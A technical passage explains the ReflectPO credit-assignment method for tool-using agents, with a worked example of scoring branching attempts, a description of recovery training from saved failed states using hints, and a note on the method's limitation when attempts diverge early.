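*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) assigns credit without looking inside the verifier. It compares attempts that begin with the same actions and observations and then diverge, much like the same-state pairs in offline training. An action's raw weight is the average score of the attempts that took it, minus the average score of all attempts that reached the same point. Suppose Rossi's eight attempts are identical up to the eighth action. Five then ask whether he wants anything else, and three of those pass. The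 remaining three attempts call the exchange tool too early and fail. Asking gets a raw weight of 3/5 − 3/8 = +0.225, and the early call gets 0 − 3/8 = −0.375. The identity check gets zero because all eight attempts took it before they diverged.

Li and Cai also use saved states to teach recovery. Before this training, a judge model found errors in 96% of Qwen3-8B's attempts on τ²-Bench, and the agent corrected all its errors in only 3.4% of those attempts. During training, the environment returns to a saved state from a failed attempt, and a stronger model gives the agent a hint about what went wrong. The agent then finishes the task. Its new actions get credit for any improvement over the original score, and the update leaves out the hint so that the agent learns to recover without it.

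ReflectPO had the best average results on two tool-use benchmarks, but its comparison of branches depends on attempts staying identical for a while. If the agent words its first message to a customer differently in every attempt, each attempt immediately becomes a separate branch. Every later action in an attempt is then scored by the result of the whole attempt, as in GRPO.
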